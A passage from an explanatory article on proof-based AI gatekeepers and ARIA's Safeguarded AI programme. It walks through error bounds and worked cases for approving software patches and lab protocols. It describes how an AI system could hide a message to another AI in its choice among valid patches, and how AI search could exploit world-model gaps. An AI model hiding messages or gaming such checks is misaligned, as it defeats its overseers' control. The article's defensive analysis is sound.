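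Dalrymple and colleagues also want proofs to take account of the chance that the model is wrong. Suppose that this chance is at most ε at each step, and that a proof shows the system to be safe in the model for n steps. In reality, it then stays safe with a probability of at least:

```text
(1 − ε)ⁿ
```

If ε is one in a million, the probability is at least 99.9% over 1,000 steps, but this lower bound falls to 37% over a million. Ammann argues that even guarantees over short periods would be valuable, since the gatekeeper can require a new proof for each period. Short periods make the proofs easier, but the risk from a wrong model still accumulates unless the monitor detects the error in time.

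The value of ε is also difficult to know. Engineers could estimate it by comparing the model with ordinary events, but an AI system that searches for effective plans may find the unusual cases where the model fails. The error bound from Cedar's random tests had the same limitation.

Ammann doesn't think the proposal suits chatbots, or problems that depend on what particular people decide to do. She recommends it for areas such as electrical grids, supply chains and software security, and hopes that many narrow gatekeepers could together cover a lot of useful work. She has in mind AI systems that could cause large-scale harm but could not discover new physical principles, which a world model would lack. These limits make the proposal much more plausible, but they also mean that formal guarantees won't cover some of the threats that worry Dickson most, such as misinformation.

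Steve Omohundro, another co-author, emphasises that engineers choose what they build. Chip designers, for example, follow design rules that keep a chip predictable, so they don't have to predict the behaviour of arbitrary arrangements of silicon. He also replies that the gatekeeper doesn't need to analyse the AI system's parameters, because the system has to supply a proof with each solution. He adds that powerful AI systems will probably find and exploit the weaknesses of anything without a proof. If he is right, guarantees would be very valuable, but they would be no easier to obtain.

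Both expect AI systems to do much of the work. For proofs, lean-zip and later projects have largely confirmed this, and Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with them. He expected modelling and specification to remain hard until AI systems surpass human experts. Progress on those two tasks is less clear. GPT-5.2, for example, raised many false alarms when it reviewed formal statements.

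### Approving a software patch

Suppose a company's payment service uses the spending check that overflows, and an AI system proposes a patch. The specification is that the new function accepts a payment exactly when the true total is within the limit. The world model is the programming language's semantics and, if the proof extends to the machine code, a description of the processor.

Ammann and Omohundro have the better argument for most of this task. The theorem covers every input, so the proof needs no data about starting conditions. AI systems can already write proofs about functions of this size, and a proof assistant can check them. The gatekeeper can compare cryptographic fingerprints of the two files to ensure that the approved patch is the one that runs.

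The specification is a weaker point. Many old programs have none, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could infer a program's intended function from its code. But an AI system might infer from the faulty function that totals are meant to wrap around after 4,294,967,295. The patch could then preserve the overflow and still come with a valid proof, so somebody has to know that the company meant ordinary addition.

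Dickson's point about the physical world still applies. A flipped bit in memory or a false ledger entry can cause a wrong payment despite the proof. But these faults would affect an unproved patch too, so the proof is still an improvement.

A correct patch could also contain a hidden message, perhaps for another AI system. If 1,024 different patches meet the specification, the choice among them can convey 10 bits of information. Ammann proposes requiring a proof that the solution is unique. The AI system can then only supply the solution or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Few programming tasks have a single acceptable solution, so she also suggests a looser limit on how much information the choice can carry.

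### Approving a laboratory protocol

Suppose an AI system proposes a protocol for making a new protein. A laboratory would order a piece of DNA, insert it into bacteria and grow them for a day. The gatekeeper has to decide whether the protocol is harmless.

A simple rule is that a DNA synthesis machine may only make sequences on a list approved by a biosafety board. Omohundro says that he and Tegmark had such a list in mind when they wrote about provably safe DNA synthesis machines. Engineers could verify the program that checks sequences against the list, though they would also have to stop people from bypassing it. But the board decides what is harmless, and the sequence of a new protein won't be on its list. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, which Omohundro co-wrote, contains a more ambitious example, in which an AI system uses a model of how molecular structures cause disease to verify that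 the risk from any given sequence stays below a limit.

Ammann describes a conservative test for one part of this problem. A virus has to enter human cells to infect a person, so scientists could examine each pairing of a viral protein with a protein on the surface of human cells, instead of simulating a body. If no pairing can let the virus in, it can't infect anyone. With 10 viral proteins and 3,000 surface proteins, they would have 30,000 pairings to examine. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies.

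This is a good answer to Dickson's claim that a whole body would need to be simulated, but scientists would still need a sound model of each pairing. A model that is right 99.9% of the time would make about 30 mistakes in 30,000 pairings, and a single mistake could let a dangerous virus through. Ammann acknowledges that her wider biosecurity plan is beyond current capabilities.

The test also covers only one way of causing harm. A toxin can harm people without infecting them, and Dickson mentions another route, DNA inserted directly into human cells. A proof of harmlessness would need a specification that covers all such routes.

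The proof also depends on starting conditions. It may assume that a tube contains the harmless strain named on its label. Someone has to test the tube to check this, though they don't need a map of a brain. Dickson is therefore right about the specification, the model and the data for a protocol that uses new biological material. If someone managed to write the final proof, a proof checker could still check it.

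### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body, has backed this approach with a £59 million programme. It began in mid-2024 under Dalrymple's direction and is due to end in late 2027. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann describes two original aims. One was to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas under mathematical guarantees. The other was to build a consensus that powerful AI should reach the world only through gatekeepers.

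The table combines her account with ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's main page.

| Area | Original plan | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for writing models and checking proofs | An open platform for models, specifications and certificates | Wider scope and more money; ARIA is still building and testing the tools |
| Machine learning | £18 million for training AI systems to use the tools | Cancelled; the money went to the tools |
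| Applications | Two phases of work on systems such as power grids | First phase continues to completion; second phase cancelled in favour of cybersecurity |

Dalrymple explained the first cancellation in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). Frontier models were improving so quickly that he expected many of the necessary abilities to arrive without a dedicated team. He thought it more likely than not that the programme would have rejected every applicant.

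ARIA gives a different reason for cancelling the second phase of applications. The programme was meant to demonstrate a safer way to offer advanced AI than a general chat service. That plan assumed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA concluded that this assumption had turned out to be wrong. Ammann, who has replaced Dalrymple as director, adds that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely. These reasons concern the speed of AI progress and the behaviour of companies and governments, so they don't settle the technical dispute with Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds.

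The programme has funded a wide range of research. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a funding notice, announced £14.2 million for software to support the tools. ARIA also chose six teams to study how specifications could reflect society's values. Nine teams worked on the first phase of applications. University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) describes one that aims to coordinate electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid. The task is similar to the street example above, but with millions of devices. Another team interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical supply chain workers and built mathematical models of the processes. It is now working with companies to build and test AI tools.

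ARIA has since committed £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, which range from containing AI agents to protecting code on Android devices. Most of this work is more like the software patch than the laboratory protocol, so it avoids many of Dickson's objections. The original call also offered £2 million to £3 million for a team of attackers to test the verified components, according to Innovate UK Business Connect. If the components withstand these attacks, the programme will have the kind of demonstration Hatfield-Dodds asked for, though only for software.

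ARIA's programme page does not yet describe a working gatekeeper around an advanced AI system. According to Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’*, Dalrymple said while still director that the science needed to make such systems reliable was unlikely to arrive in time, given the economic pressure. He recommended controlling the systems and limiting the damage as the next best option.
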